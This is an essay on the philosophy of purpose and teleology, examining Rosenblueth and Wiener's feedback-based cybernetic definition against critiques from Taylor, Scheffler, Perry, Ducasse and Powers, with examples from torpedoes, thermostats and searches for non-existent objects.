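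This kind of uncertainty is common in science and gives no special reason to doubt claims about a machine's goal. A torpedo that has run toward the loudest sound twenty times might do something different on the twenty-first, just as the next piece of copper might fail to conduct electricity. More trials reduce the uncertainty, and Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept whatever remains.

The identical torpedoes from the two factories support the claim that, beyond what its makers wanted, there is no fact about what a torpedo itself is trying to do. An observer could have the blueprints, the wiring and the records of a thousand runs, and know exactly what each torpedo will do in any situation. Two people who agree on all of this could still describe the same torpedo differently, one as a faulty weapon and the other as a good practice torpedo, because they judge it by different people's purposes.

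An observer's interests matter in choosing between descriptions of a machine's goal only when those descriptions agree about everything the machine would do. When they disagree, the machine's behavior can show that one is wrong. For example, anyone who thinks the torpedo's goal is to reach the ferry will make false predictions when the ferry stops its engines.

Because Rosenblueth and Wiener define purpose by behavior, they cannot allow a difference between two goals that no possible behavior would reveal. If the trials so far fit both goals, they can say that the observer has not yet run enough of them. But if every possible trial fits both, they must say that the machine has both goals, or that the two descriptions amount to the same thing. This is quite plausible for a torpedo but harder to accept for a person, who may know that she intends one thing and not the other even if nobody else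 could ever tell.

Trials can also identify a definite end in things that have no purpose in any ordinary sense. If someone holds a bar magnet beside a compass, the needle swings away from north and lines up with the combined field of the magnet and the Earth. This shows that the needle was never directed to north as such, just as the loudspeaker showed that the torpedo was not directed to ships, but it does not show that the needle has a purpose.

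Biologists face the same choice when they attribute goals to living things. In *Goal attributions in biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha asks whether these attributions are literally true and, if not, whether they are an anthropomorphic bias or a valuable heuristic, a way of thinking that helps research without being strictly correct. A captain who thinks of the torpedo as seeking loud sounds will know to stop the engines. But the captain could reach the same conclusion without attributing a goal to the torpedo, by knowing that it turns toward whichever hydrophone picks up more sound.

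## Can behavior be purposeful without feedback, or when its goal does not exist?

One purposeful act without feedback is enough to refute the claim that purpose requires feedback, and such acts are common. A darts player can adjust her arm until she lets go, but she cannot correct the dart's flight. A man who posts a letter does not steer it to the right house. Both act for a purpose, but neither can correct the last stage, when the dart or letter reaches its target.

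The 1943 scheme already has a place for these acts. The darts player's throw belongs with the snake's strike, which Rosenblueth and colleagues counted as purposeful, so it fits their official definition. But it is a counterexample to their statement that all purposeful behavior requires feedback, and the paper therefore can't be read as claiming that purpose simply is feedback.

A defender of the feedback definition could look for feedback across several throws. Suppose the first dart lands 8 centimeters below the bull. The player aims higher, and the next two land 4 and then 2 centimeters low. No dart corrects its own flight, but the player uses each miss to adjust the next throw, and the error shrinks much as the torpedo's does. This is a fair description of practice, but a player who throws only one dart also has a purpose, and whether she has it cannot depend on whether she throws another.

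The reason behind that sentence was a more modest claim, that attaining a goal requires signals from it "at some time". The darts player meets this condition because she saw the board before she threw. A castaway who throws a message in a bottle into the sea does not, because he never sees or hears the stranger who will pick it up. Yet if a stranger finds the message and sends a ship, the castaway gets what he wanted. He knows that people walk on beaches and can read, but he learned this through signals from other people. If these count as signals from the goal, so does almost anything a person has ever learned.

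The reason also applies only to goals that somebody attains. Purposeful behavior often fails, and even if success needs a signal, it does not follow that trying does. A castaway whose bottle sinks still threw it in order to be rescued.

### Looking for something that is not there

Some searches are bound to fail because the thing sought does not exist. A man feels along a shelf in the dark for matches, although his wife used the last one that morning. In medieval romances, knights search for the Holy Grail, the cup from the Last Supper, and we can suppose that no such cup ever existed. If a goal is an object that sends signals, it is hard to see what the goal of these searches could be. This is the problem of the missing goal-object, the thing in the surroundings toward which behavior is directed. Nahas credits Taylor's 1950 critique with raising the underlying issue, that the theory needs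 goals an observer can locate in the environment.

The 1943 definition describes a goal as a final condition and not as an object, but this does not avoid the problem, because a final condition that has not yet come about cannot send signals. If the torpedo's goal is its contact with the hull, that goal does not exist during the run. Israel Scheffler made this argument in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), and Edit Rózsahegyi sets out his reasoning in a Hungarian article, *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* ("On the philosophical content of the cybernetic concept of 'inner goal'", 1969). Scheffler reasons that signals from the goal are supposed to guide the behavior while it is going on, and the final condition comes too late to do so. The goal must therefore be the object with which the behaving thing is going to come into correlation, and that object has to exist the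 whole time.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's own examples fit this interpretation. In Rózsahegyi's account of them, a sound-guided torpedo's goal is the source of the sound, a light-seeking machine's goal is the light, and a mechanical dog's goal is the rabbit it chases. Each goal is a thing that is present during the chase.

The argument against the theory then runs as follows.

1. Behavior is purposeful only if signals from its goal direct it at some time.
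2. Only an object that exists, or once existed, can send signals.
3. Some purposeful behavior is a search for an object that has never existed.
4. So some purposeful behavior gets no signals from its goal, and the requirement in line 1 is false.

A behaviorist can't easily deny that a search for matches that aren't there is purposeful. Two men might make identical movements along identical shelves in identical dark kitchens, with a box of matches at the far end of only one shelf. Until a hand touches the box, an observer can find no difference in what the men do. If purpose depends on the nature of the act, as Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted, either both men have a purpose or neither does.

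The words "at some time" help with some missing objects. A woman may look for a letter without knowing that her husband has burned it. The letter no longer exists, but it once did, and she saw it. The philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld argued similarly in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) that only past experience, not a future event, guides people who find their misplaced car keys. He is surely right about the keys, and his point answers the worry that seeking something involves a cause that works backward in time. It also covers the empty shelf, if the man remembers the box. But nobody has seen the Grail, so no memory of it can direct the search. At most, the knights have heard stories, and the Grail was not the source of those stories.

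American philosophers knew of the difficulty long before cybernetics. Edwin Holt defined purpose by the outside object toward which an organism behaves. In his thought experiment, as Nahas describes it, a creature has an eyespot on one side and a fin on the other. Light on the eyespot makes the fin flap, and the creature turns in a circle. With a second eyespot and fin on the opposite side, it swims toward the light. Holt thought that only the second creature really behaves, because what it does refers to something beyond itself. But his account would have trouble explaining a creature that went looking for a lamp in the dark, because there would be nothing for its behavior to refer to.

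Ralph Barton Perry supplied a case of this kind in "Docility and Purposiveness" (1918). He pointed out that someone hunting for a pin is not hunting for any particular pin, and can keep hunting even if there is no pin in the room. Perry's solution was to make the object hypothetical. The hunter's present behavior is like a lock, and finding a pin is like a key that would fit it. A locksmith can tell from the lock what shape of key would open it, even if nobody has cut one. Perry thought the behavior likewise determines what would complete it, whether or not that thing exists.

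Perry's proposal explains the search for the pin without requiring signals from an absent object. Its weakness is that more than one object might satisfy the same search, which links Scheffler's two difficulties. A theory that requires a real object cannot explain what his cat is seeking at an empty mousehole. But if the theory lets the cat seek a hypothetical mouse, then by the same test the cat is also seeking hypothetical cream, which is not its goal. Scheffler did not think that appealing to imagined circumstances could save such theories.

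Besides the hypothetical object, Perry supposed that a "higher propensity" inside the animal drives its repeated attempts and determines what counts as success, while a lower propensity produces each particular attempt. The pin hunter lifts the rug, then looks under the chair, and stops at a pin but not at a button. The higher propensity would rule out the cream, provided an observer can find out what that propensity is. Nahas complains, with some justice, that it was never quite clear what a propensity was, and that the word often stood in for more loaded notions such as trying or impulse.

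### Rosenblueth and Wiener's situations

Holt had tried a different remedy, proposing that complex behavior may concern a whole situation rather than a single object in it. Nahas compares a passage in Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 reply with this idea. The idea appeals to anyone who wants goals to exist in the world, because a situation can exist even when the object sought does not. For the man at the shelf, the darkness of the kitchen and the unlit stove are real and can affect him.

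But the situation explains why he is searching better than it explains what he is searching for. In the same dark kitchen with the same cold stove, he might be feeling for matches, a lighter or a flashlight. A fuller description, in which matches would be useful and seem to be on the shelf, depends on how things look to the man, and therefore on what he expects to find. Perry had started with expectation. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he recalled provisionally defining purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. That definition allows for a missing object, because people can expect things that do not exist, but it is little help to someone who wants to recognize purpose without asking what goes on inside the agent.

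Rosenblueth and Wiener had another possible answer, although it is not clear that they saw how much it could explain. According to Rózsahegyi, they allowed that a light-sensitive machine's goal may be to avoid light rather than seek it. In a room with a lamp and no shadows, a light-avoiding machine would keep moving away from the lamp, and it would stop in a dark corner if there were one. The dark corner does not exist, but the machine still gets plenty of signals, all from the lamp. So behavior can depend on real signals even when its goal does not exist, as long as the signals need not come from the goal.

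This improves on the 1943 wording, which refers to signals from the goal, but it changes the theory. A light-seeking machine and a light-avoiding machine can receive exactly the same light, yet one moves toward the lamp and the other moves away. Neither the lamp nor its signals can explain the difference, which must lie in how somebody wired the machines. Rózsahegyi also concludes that a machine's internal structure gives the signals their meaning, and that the goal is a relation between machine and object which neither determines alone.

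### A target inside the system

The later and better answer to the missing goal-object puts the target inside the system. When someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees in a room at 17, it turns on the heating because of the 3-degree error. No room at 20 degrees exists to send it a signal. Only the air at 17 degrees and the setting of 20 act on the thermostat, and both already exist. The setting is a reference value, a target held inside the system, which the system compares with what it senses. Thermostats had long been part of the discussion, and Nahas finds what may be the earliest suggestion that such a machine could be teleological in papers from 1916 and 1917 by the psychologist Howard Warren and by Perry.

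The target state need not exist later, either. If a room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, a 2,000-watt heater can keep it at most 20 degrees warmer than outdoors. On a night at −5 degrees, the room gets no warmer than 15. A thermostat set to 20 therefore has an error of at least 5 degrees all night and keeps the heater on until morning, working toward a temperature that the room never reaches.

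Cziko explains the same mechanism in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* with a car's cruise control. The driver reaches 65 miles per hour and presses a button, and the system keeps that speed as its reference. If the car later reaches 70, the system subtracts 70 from 65, gets −5, and reduces the fuel. It does this without detecting whether a hill or a tailwind caused the change. Cziko stresses that the desired speed has an effect now because a signal inside the system represents it, not because a future state acts on the present. In this example the reference records a speed the car once had, much as the woman remembers her burned letter. A thermostat better answers the objection about a missing goal-object, because its owner can set it to a temperature the room has never had.

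William Powers, an engineer who spent decades applying control theory to psychology, made reference values the center of his account of purpose. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) traces a long confusion to a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, in which an arrow marked "input" enters from the left and meets the feedback. Biologists and psychologists took this arrow for a stimulus, something the organism senses, but it stands for the reference value, or target. Engineers draw it as coming from outside because people set the targets of machines. Nobody can set an organism's reference values from outside, so processes inside it must set them, and Powers writes that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

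His correction applies to the 1943 paper even where the goal-object is present. A torpedo can use a ship's sound to detect where the ship is, but its wiring determines how it responds. With the wiring reversed, it would use the same sound to steer away. The phrase "signals from the goal" conflates what the system senses and the target state it compares this with. Separating the two makes the search for an absent thing less mysterious, because the absent thing never had to supply the target state.

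### What the repair costs

A reference value is part of a system's inner organization, which the behavioristic method was supposed to leave out. If the man at the shelf has a purpose because of something stored in his head, then his act alone does not settle whether it is purposeful. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that Taylor and Scheffler had mainly criticized "black box" assumptions like those of the behavioristic method and the word "teleological", while both sides more or less took feedback for granted. On that view, moving the goal inside the system preserves the importance of feedback by giving up what the critics had mainly attacked.

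The cost may be smaller than it looks, because one can sometimes find a reference value from outside. Powers begins his own mathematics by treating an organism as nothing more than a connection between physical quantities that go in and physical quantities that come out. He expects an adjustable constant in that connection to turn into observable evidence of an inner purpose. A simplified version for a heated room shows how this could work. Let *d* be the temperature the room would have without heating, *o* the number of degrees the heater adds, *i* the temperature the thermostat senses, and *r* the reference value. If the heater works in proportion to the error, then

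*o* = *G*(*r* − *i*) and *i* = *o* + *d*,

where *G* measures how strongly the system reacts. Putting the two together gives

*i* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*).

With a reference of 20 degrees and *G* = 99, a room that would be at 10 degrees unheated is kept at 19.9, and the heater adds 9.9. If the unheated temperature drops to 0, the heater adds 19.8 and the room falls only to 19.8. Someone who has never seen the dial can work out the reference value from these readings, just as an observer could locate the target of the machine that corrects too strongly. The heater added 9.9 degrees more when the room was 0.1 degrees cooler, so if the room warmed by 0.1 from 19.9, the remaining 9.9 degrees of heating would stop. The reference is therefore 20.0.

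But the same method finds a "reference value" for a marble in a bowl. If you push the marble a little way up the side, gravity pushes it back, more strongly the farther it goes, and a line plotting the force against the marble's position reaches zero at the bottom. Nobody thinks that the marble holds a target and compares its position with that target. To say that the thermostat does, one has to look inside and find a part that stores the setting and a part that responds to the difference. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not object to looking inside things, which they called the functional method, and Nahas notes their view that the two methods could help each other. But they could not let the functional method decide what has a purpose without changing their definition.

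A reference value also does not show whose purpose it is. In Rózsahegyi's view, a machine's final state exists beforehand only in its designer's mind, so the machine's goals make sense only as part of human activity. She compares the machine to a hunter's gun. The hunter has the hit in mind before the bullet reaches the animal, and the maker designed the gun for that purpose. This is plausible for thermostats, since somebody chose 20 degrees. But it does not solve the general problem of missing goals, because the designer must then have in mind a goal that does not exist, and the feedback theory set out to explain how a mind can do that.

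An experimenter cannot reset a person's goal as one resets a thermostat. In a tracking task, a subject uses a control to keep a moving marker next to a fixed line on a screen. Powers points out that the subject could instead keep the marker a steady distance to one side. The experimenter's equipment would record an error, but the subject would see none. The experimenter could only stop the experiment and persuade the subject to aim at the line. Cziko gives the example of a driver who speeds up to annoy a passenger who has asked him to slow down.

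### Could a number stand for the Grail?

A thermostat's setting of 20 represents a temperature only because the thermostat is connected to a sensor that responds to temperature. If we replace that sensor with one that measures humidity and leave the setting alone, the target becomes 20 percent humidity. The knight has no instrument that responds to Grails, so he needs a description of the Grail, such as a cup of a certain age and shape that Christ used at the Last Supper, and he must be able to tell whether a given cup fits it.

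If neither the Grail nor the philosopher's stone exists, a relation to an object cannot distinguish the knight's search from the alchemist's, because neither man has an object to be related to. Yet they are plainly looking for different things. An account based on inner targets can explain this, since the two men carry different descriptions and would stop at different finds. The philosopher Franz Brentano had argued in 1874 that this ability to be directed at things that need not exist is a mark of the mental. Stored descriptions at least make it possible to see how a physical system could have something like it.

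It is less clear that a description gives the knight negative feedback. The thermostat's error is a number of degrees, and its fall from 3 to 1 as the room warms from 17 to 19 shows that the heating works. When the knight compares a cup with his description, he learns only that it does not match. After ten wrong cups he is no closer to the Grail in any sense that could guide him, because there is no distance between him and something that does not exist. He can count the castles he has left to search, and that number falls, but it measures the progress of the search and not how near he is to the cup. Someone hunting for a pin in a room without pins can likewise measure only how much of the carpet is left to search.

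Powers connected large goals with small ones by proposing that organisms contain a hierarchy of control systems, in which higher systems set the reference values of lower ones. The knight wants the Grail, so he wants to reach a certain castle, so he wants to keep his horse on a certain road. The road is real and he can see when he is drifting off it, so feedback can guide nearly everything he does from hour to hour, even if the Grail does not exist. Cziko thinks the success of simple control systems suggests that a similar mechanism, with far more complex parts, underlies aims such as building a house or writing a book. He may be right, but the original difficulty remains at the top of the hierarchy, which does not explain what makes the knight's journey a search for the Grail rather than a series of trips to castles.

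On Powers's account, a control system controls what it senses. A thermostat with a candle under its sensor stops heating a cold room because it responds only to the temperature it measures. Suppose a forger makes a cup that matches the Grail of the stories in every detail that anyone could see or touch. The knight finds it, goes home and ends his search. His perceptions match his target, but he has failed to get what he wanted, which was the cup from the Last Supper. If he later learns about the forger, he will set out again, although the cup has not changed. To account for this, the reference value would have to include his beliefs about where the cup came from.

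## Should purpose be judged from behavior alone, or from what an agent believes and wants?

The knight keeps searching because he wants the Grail and believes that it exists. Taylor based his own account of purpose on such wants and beliefs, but he offered it only after Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he had attacked their conception without offering one himself, which they thought weakened his criticisms. In his rejoinder, Taylor agreed that the complaint was fair and that the omission had made his paper less interesting, but he did not agree that it had weakened his case.

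Logically, Taylor was right that a critic can show a definition is flawed without offering a replacement. But whether he had a replacement matters in practice, because scientists who need a concept of purpose may reasonably keep a flawed one until someone offers a better one.

### Why judge purpose by behavior?

Rosenblueth and Wiener argue that purpose can be recognized from behavior alone, partly because people recognized it before they understood anatomy. They could tell that a dog was after a hare long before anyone knew what nerves do. Aristotle wrongly thought the brain cooled the blood, but he could still describe how animals get food and protect their young. If purpose consisted in some particular inner structure, nobody before modern anatomy would have had good grounds for attributing a purpose to anything.

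Rosenblueth and Wiener also wanted a single method for studying organisms and machines. Near the end of their reply they wrote that "as objects of scientific enquiry, humans do not differ from machines", a claim about how to study people that leaves open what people are. In a 1945 paper that Nahas quotes, they had pointed out that different physical structures can produce the same output from the same input. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, and it would be odd to define timekeeping by pendulums. Similarly, few people would deny that an octopus unscrewing a jar to reach a crab has a purpose just because most of its nerve cells are in its arms. Rosenblueth and Wiener could ask why a machine that did the same thing in the same circumstances should have to meet some further condition to count as purposeful.

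This is a good argument against anyone who thinks purpose requires a human brain. It is weaker against Taylor, who could answer that the octopus wants the crab, however its nerves are arranged, and that nobody has shown that the machine wants anything.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also argue that the concept of purpose is useful. Suppose engineers test a sound-guided torpedo from ten starting points against ships on ten different courses. They could record a hundred separate tracks, or say that the torpedo heads for the strongest sound, which predicts all hundred and many more untried ones. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues had similarly defended the concept as vague but worth keeping. The single description does replace many separate records, but its usefulness comes from knowing what the torpedo heads for, and Taylor could accept that knowledge without calling it knowledge of a purpose.

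Rózsahegyi thinks that Taylor and Scheffler misjudged the cyberneticians' achievement by treating a special principle of one science, useful for analyzing self-correcting machines, as a definition of purpose in general. She grants that Taylor is right about conscious human action, but objects that he uses this point against the cybernetic principle without asking what the principle could mean in its own field. Her reading would reconcile the two sides. However, Rosenblueth and Wiener encouraged the broader reading by applying their definition to people as well as torpedoes, and she agrees that they went beyond their special principle without noticing.

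### Behaviorism and the runaway car

Rosenblueth and Wiener could reject speculation about inner structure without rejecting beliefs and desires. Nahas describes American philosophers and psychologists, among them Perry, Holt and the psychologist Edward Tolman, who thought belief and intention were closely tied to how a creature behaves in the world, rather than hidden in its head. On that view, an observer who sees a dog dig where it buried a bone sees something of what the dog believes. Wiener thought the behaviorists had not gone far enough. He told the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in a 1942 letter that none of them had "ever really understood the possibilities of behavior".

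The British philosopher C. D. Broad had doubted in 1925 that such a position was stable. He distinguished *molar* behaviorism, which concerns the overt actions of a whole organism, from *molecular* behaviorism, which also counts changes inside the body, such as a rise in blood pressure. Broad predicted that criticism would push molar behaviorists into molecular behaviorism, and that the theory would lose most of its interest in the process.

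Taylor's rejoinder criticizes Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of the car that follows a man. As Rózsahegyi reports Taylor's argument, a car may follow a pedestrian, draw closer and even hit him without showing what its driver intended. The driver may have meant to kill the man or only to frighten him, or the brakes may have failed, in which case the collision had no purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener could ask for more observations. If the pedestrian jumps aside, a murderous driver will turn after him, while a driver whose brakes have failed will probably steer away. But if the car kills the man at once, there is nothing more to observe, and the driver still either meant to kill him or did not. A behaviorist could say that the driver's purpose is a matter of what the car *would* have done if the man had jumped. Yet something must make it true that the car would have turned, presumably something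 inside the driver, and Broad expected the behaviorist to end up appealing to something internal.

This does not refute the behavioral view. A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and people can define solubility by what sugar does in water and leave the molecular explanation to chemists. Purpose could be the same kind of disposition. But Rosenblueth and Wiener would then have to say that the nature of a single act may not reveal its purpose.

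### Ducasse's three conditions

In his rejoinder, Taylor credits the idea for his own analysis to C. J. Ducasse, a longtime philosophy teacher at Brown. In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), Ducasse argues that to explain a fact is to suppose another fact from which it follows under a known law. For example, we can explain an apple's fall by supposing that something shook the tree, because shaking a tree makes ripe apples fall. The wind may have shaken it, or a boy may have shaken it because he wanted an apple. The explanation is teleological if it was the boy.

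Ducasse calls an act purposive if it meets these conditions, where *X* is the act and *Y* is the result:

1. The performer believes in a law connecting the two, for example that if *X* occurs, *Y* occurs.
2. The performer desires that *Y* occur.
3. The belief and the desire together cause the performer to do *X*.

The third condition rules out lucky accidents. Suppose the boy wants an apple and knows that shaking the tree would bring one down, but leans on the trunk to tie his shoe and dislodges one. He has the right belief and desire, but they are not why he leans on the tree.

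According to Rózsahegyi, Taylor holds that purposeful behavior requires a desire and a belief about some future state. Both exist before the behavior, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. The result need not occur, because in Ducasse's analysis the link between act and result enters the explanation "not as something true, but only as something believed". Taylor's view can therefore explain how people search for things that do not exist.

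Ducasse denied that self-correction is purposive. One of his examples is Stevenson Smith's tank with the floating ball, which Ducasse calls automatic but purely mechanical. He thinks people call the restored water level an "end" rather than an effect only because they are interested in it and want it to occur.

Ducasse was equally wary of inferring purpose from physiology. A healthy animal keeps the proportion of salts in its blood steady, which can look like evidence of a purpose. Ducasse compares this reasoning to that of a pious man who visited a hospital ward and saw God's mercy in the fact that none of the wounded soldiers had been hit in a vital organ, when the soldiers who had been were in the graveyard. Similarly, an animal that failed to regulate its salts would be sick or dead, so observers who look only at healthy animals are bound to find steady salt levels. This is a shrewd warning,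 but it does not apply to a tested torpedo, because the engineers can count the misses as well as the hits.

### The driver, the torpedo and the broken chair

The conditions fit ordinary human acts well. In an example from Alston (1986), a driver wants a motor to run, believes that turning the key will start it, and turns the key because of that desire and belief. The act is purposive even if the battery is dead and the motor stays silent. If the driver's sleeve catches on the key and turns it, the motor starts, but the driver did not act for that purpose.

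A torpedo that homes on sound has no obvious counterpart to the driver's desire or belief. It has microphones, a rudder and a circuit connecting them. Its makers wanted it to reach ships and believed that this circuit would steer it there, so their act of building it was purposive. By Ducasse's definition, the torpedo's own turn toward a ship is purposive only if the torpedo also has a belief and a desire. He wrote that it is contradictory to call events in inanimate nature purposive without attributing belief and desire to nature, as people do when they view those events as acts of God.

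However, Taylor used "belief" very broadly. He noted that if a man's chair collapses under him, one may say he believed it would hold him, although he had not thought of the chair or its condition. Taylor treated desire the same way. He needed this breadth because people do most things without rehearsing their reasons. A driver who starts her car every morning, for example, does not tell herself that turning the key starts the motor.

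The broader the meaning of "belief", the harder it is to deny that a torpedo has beliefs. We say that the man believed the unsound chair would hold him because he sat on it without testing it, as he would have done with a sound one. A torpedo that swerves toward a towed noisemaker likewise does what it would have done with a ship. If belief does not require conscious thought, Taylor cannot deny that the torpedo has beliefs merely because it has no conscious thoughts.

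He could point instead to how many uses a belief has. If the man believes that the chair will hold him, he may sit on it, stand on it to change a light bulb, or offer it to a friend of about his weight, depending on what he wants. If he learns that a leg is cracked, all of these acts change at once. But unless an engineer rebuilds it, the torpedo cannot use the direction of a sound it registers to keep away from the ship, warn another torpedo or wait until dark.

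This test excludes simple machines, but not all machines. A delivery cart could store a map of a hospital separately from its next destination. If somebody changes the destination from the pharmacy to the laundry, the cart uses the same map to plan a different route. If it detects a blocked corridor, it corrects the map, which also changes its routes to several other places. The map works somewhat like a belief and the destination somewhat like a desire. Someone could doubt that the resemblance is close enough, but they would need a reason beyond the fact that the cart is a machine.

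Ducasse's analysis allows for this. He held that his definition is essentially the same whether one describes belief and desire in terms of consciousness or of nerve currents. If they are particular mechanisms, an act is purposive when those mechanisms cause it. He concluded that mechanism and teleology are logically compatible. He was thinking of nervous systems, not hospital carts, but once he allows belief to be a mechanism, he needs a reason for saying that only nerves can provide it. Defenders of the belief-desire account may then disagree with Rosenblueth and Wiener more about which machines have purposes than about whether any can.

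### How much must an agent believe?

Ducasse's belief condition needs careful reading even when applied to people. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes a woman, Ayesha, who surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She has no doubt about her purpose, but she doesn't at first know why a kiss should console him. Her action still meets Ducasse's condition, which requires only that she believe the kiss will console Tom, not that she know how it works.

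Acts that are unlikely to succeed are a greater problem. A castaway who throws a bottle into the sea doesn't believe that if he throws it, somebody will rescue him. Ducasse allows for some of these cases by accepting belief in a law of another form, that *only if X* occurs does *Y* occur. The castaway may think that nobody will come unless he throws the bottle. But suppose he can also light a fire on the beach. Then he doesn't believe that the bottle will bring a ship, or that only the bottle can. He believes only that it raises his chances, perhaps from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. That belief is surely enough to make the throw purposive, so the condition should require only a belief that the act makes the result more likely.

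Ducasse denied that a squirrel storing nuts acts purposively, since nobody thinks it believes it will starve next winter if it doesn't. He seems right that the squirrel has no such belief about winter. But it may have a smaller purpose, such as getting the nut into the ground, and it may believe, in Taylor's broad sense, that digging will do this. To decide, an observer would have to see what the squirrel does when the ground is frozen or the hole already contains a nut. People who use the belief-desire account therefore have to rely on behavior for much of their evidence.

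### Is purpose the pattern itself?

Taylor could accept that evidence and still treat behavior as only a sign of purpose, not the purpose itself. Doctors recognize measles by its rash, but the rash is not the disease, and a patient may have measles before it appears. Winning a race, however, consists of crossing the finish line first. Rosenblueth and Wiener's statement that purpose must be recognizable from the act could mean either that behavior is a sign of purpose, as the rash is of measles, or that purpose consists of behavior, as winning consists of crossing the line first.

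If behavior is only evidence of purpose, as a rash is evidence of an illness, Rosenblueth and Wiener's statement does not conflict with Taylor's account, since people usually infer what others want and believe from what they do. But then an observer could be wrong about an agent's purpose even after watching all of its behavior, and could correct the mistake by learning about its inner organization. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to exclude such facts, so they needed the stronger claim that having a purpose is the same as behaving, or being disposed to behave, in a certain way.

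Taylor remarks that agents need not watch their own behavior to learn their purposes. This counts against the stronger claim, that a purpose is nothing but a pattern of behavior. A woman who gets up to fetch her glasses knows what she is after before she takes a step, while an observer would have to wait and see whether she passes the kitchen, opens the study door and picks up the glasses. If her purpose were nothing but this pattern, it is hard to see how she could know her purpose before any of the behavior had happened.

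But the argument is not conclusive. People also know without looking whether their legs are crossed, and that is a physical fact anybody in the room can observe, so knowing something without observation does not show that it is a special kind of thing. The woman might know in the same direct way how she is disposed to act. The remark does show that observing behavior cannot be the only way to find out about a purpose, and a theory that relies entirely on what an outside observer can see should explain why.

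### What Perry had already said

Taylor also said that the cyberneticians' thesis was old. In a note to the rejoinder, he wrote that Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis more than thirty years earlier and had used examples now familiar from cybernetics, such as the thermostat and the governor that keeps a steam engine's speed steady.

Perry does discuss both, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, under the name of *compensatory adjustment*. Something disturbs a system, and the system responds in a way that cancels the disturbance. He sums up the pattern as

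*E* + *R* = *C*,

where *E* is the action of the environment, *R* is the response and *C* is a constant result. With a thermostat, *C* is the steady temperature of the room. Perry thought it irrelevant that people had designed such devices, since similar ones might have arisen in nature.

Perry was more careful than Rosenblueth and Wiener about which cases to exclude. An ordinary clock tends *toward* a state of rest because it runs down, but it would tend to *maintain* a state only if it had a mechanism that rewound the spring. A candle flame regains its shape after a gust, but Perry excluded it because the flame does nothing to counteract the gust. The causes that shaped it operate as before once the gust has passed. He also assumed that an adjusting system has its own reserve of energy, which the disturbance releases. A compass needle, which Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted as an example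 in 1950, has no such reserve, so he could have excluded it.

Perry's scheme covers more than thermostats. In *progressive adjustment*, a system works toward a state it has not yet reached, as a growing plant does. In *preparatory adjustment*, it begins to respond before a disturbance does any harm, as when a bird flies south at the first signs of autumn. Preparatory adjustment resembles what the 1943 paper calls predictive behavior, so Taylor's charge is largely fair. However, Perry did not work out the engineering of feedback or connect it with diseases of the nervous system.

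Taylor's short note does not mention how close Perry came to accepting the thesis. Perry saw no "absolute ground for rejecting the terminology of purpose" in these cases, and he thought it more important to distinguish principles than to label them. He preferred to reserve the word for plastic adjustment, meaning adjustment that the system can modify. With a thermostat, anyone who knows the temperature and the rule can deduce the response, so the response occurs because of the temperature, not because of the result it will bring. Perry thought a response is purposive only if its result makes the difference to whether it occurs.

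Suppose somebody secretly replaces the heater with a cooling unit. At 17 degrees, the thermostat switches the unit on, and it leaves the unit running as the room falls to 16 and then 15, because it responds only to the temperature. A person who turned a dial for warmth and felt the room getting colder would soon turn it back, because their response depends on whether turning the dial warms the room.

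An observer can see this difference without asking anyone about beliefs or desires. Perry's distinction thus offers Rosenblueth and Wiener a stricter behavioral test, but they might not have wanted it, because their torpedo fails it. If somebody reverses the torpedo's rudder connections, it will turn away from the ship and keep turning away, however badly this works.

### Does desire explain purpose?

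Taylor's account has a similar basic weakness. A desire is already directed at something, and this directedness is much of what makes purpose puzzling. The natural way to explain why the boy's state is a desire for an apple and not for a pear is to say that it leads him to reach for apples, pass over pears and stop looking once he has an apple. But this explanation relies on goal-directed behavior, which Taylor set out to explain.

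The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reverses Taylor's order of explanation. He holds that a theory of belief and desire must be part of a broader theory of goals, and that it must say what behavior has to be like before anyone can reasonably interpret it as showing beliefs and desires. He expects these concepts to apply strongly to people and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and only through weaker analogues to simpler animals. If he is right, it was at least sensible for Rosenblueth and Wiener to look for purpose in behavior first.

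Taylor's account would still be informative. A lawyer can define theft in terms of ownership, and the definition correctly separates theft from borrowing even though ownership needs explaining too. Taylor's account likewise uses belief and desire to separate the boy who shakes the tree from the boy who ties his shoe. Desire also doesn't reduce easily to behavior, since a woman may want it to rain on her garden without doing anything about it. But anyone puzzled that a physical thing can aim at something will be just as puzzled that it can want something.

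### Taylor's change of mind

In *Action and Purpose* (1966), Taylor abandoned the kind of causal analysis he had drawn from Ducasse. He now held that purpose cannot be reduced to causes, and that an action is brought about by the agent, not by some event inside the agent. One of his examples counts against his earlier view. A shy man in an audience badly wants to attract the speaker's attention, but only fidgets and blushes. His fidgeting catches the speaker's eye, as he may well have realized it would, but he did not fidget *in order to* attract attention.

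Ducasse's wording may avoid the problem in this version of the story, because he requires the belief to help cause the act, and the man's fidgeting seems to come from desire and nerves alone. But suppose the thought that fidgeting would attract attention makes the man more nervous, and so makes him fidget. His belief and desire now jointly cause the act, and it still has no purpose. A defender of the causal analysis has to add that the belief and desire must cause the act in the right way, and it is not easy to say what that way is without mentioning purpose.

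Malcolm, in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), made a related case against explaining human action mechanically. He imagined a complete theory of the nervous system that explained every movement by earlier states of the body and general laws. The theory would account for a man's movements as he walked across a room without referring to his desires or intentions. Malcolm argued that this account would be incompatible with explaining the same movements by the man's purpose.

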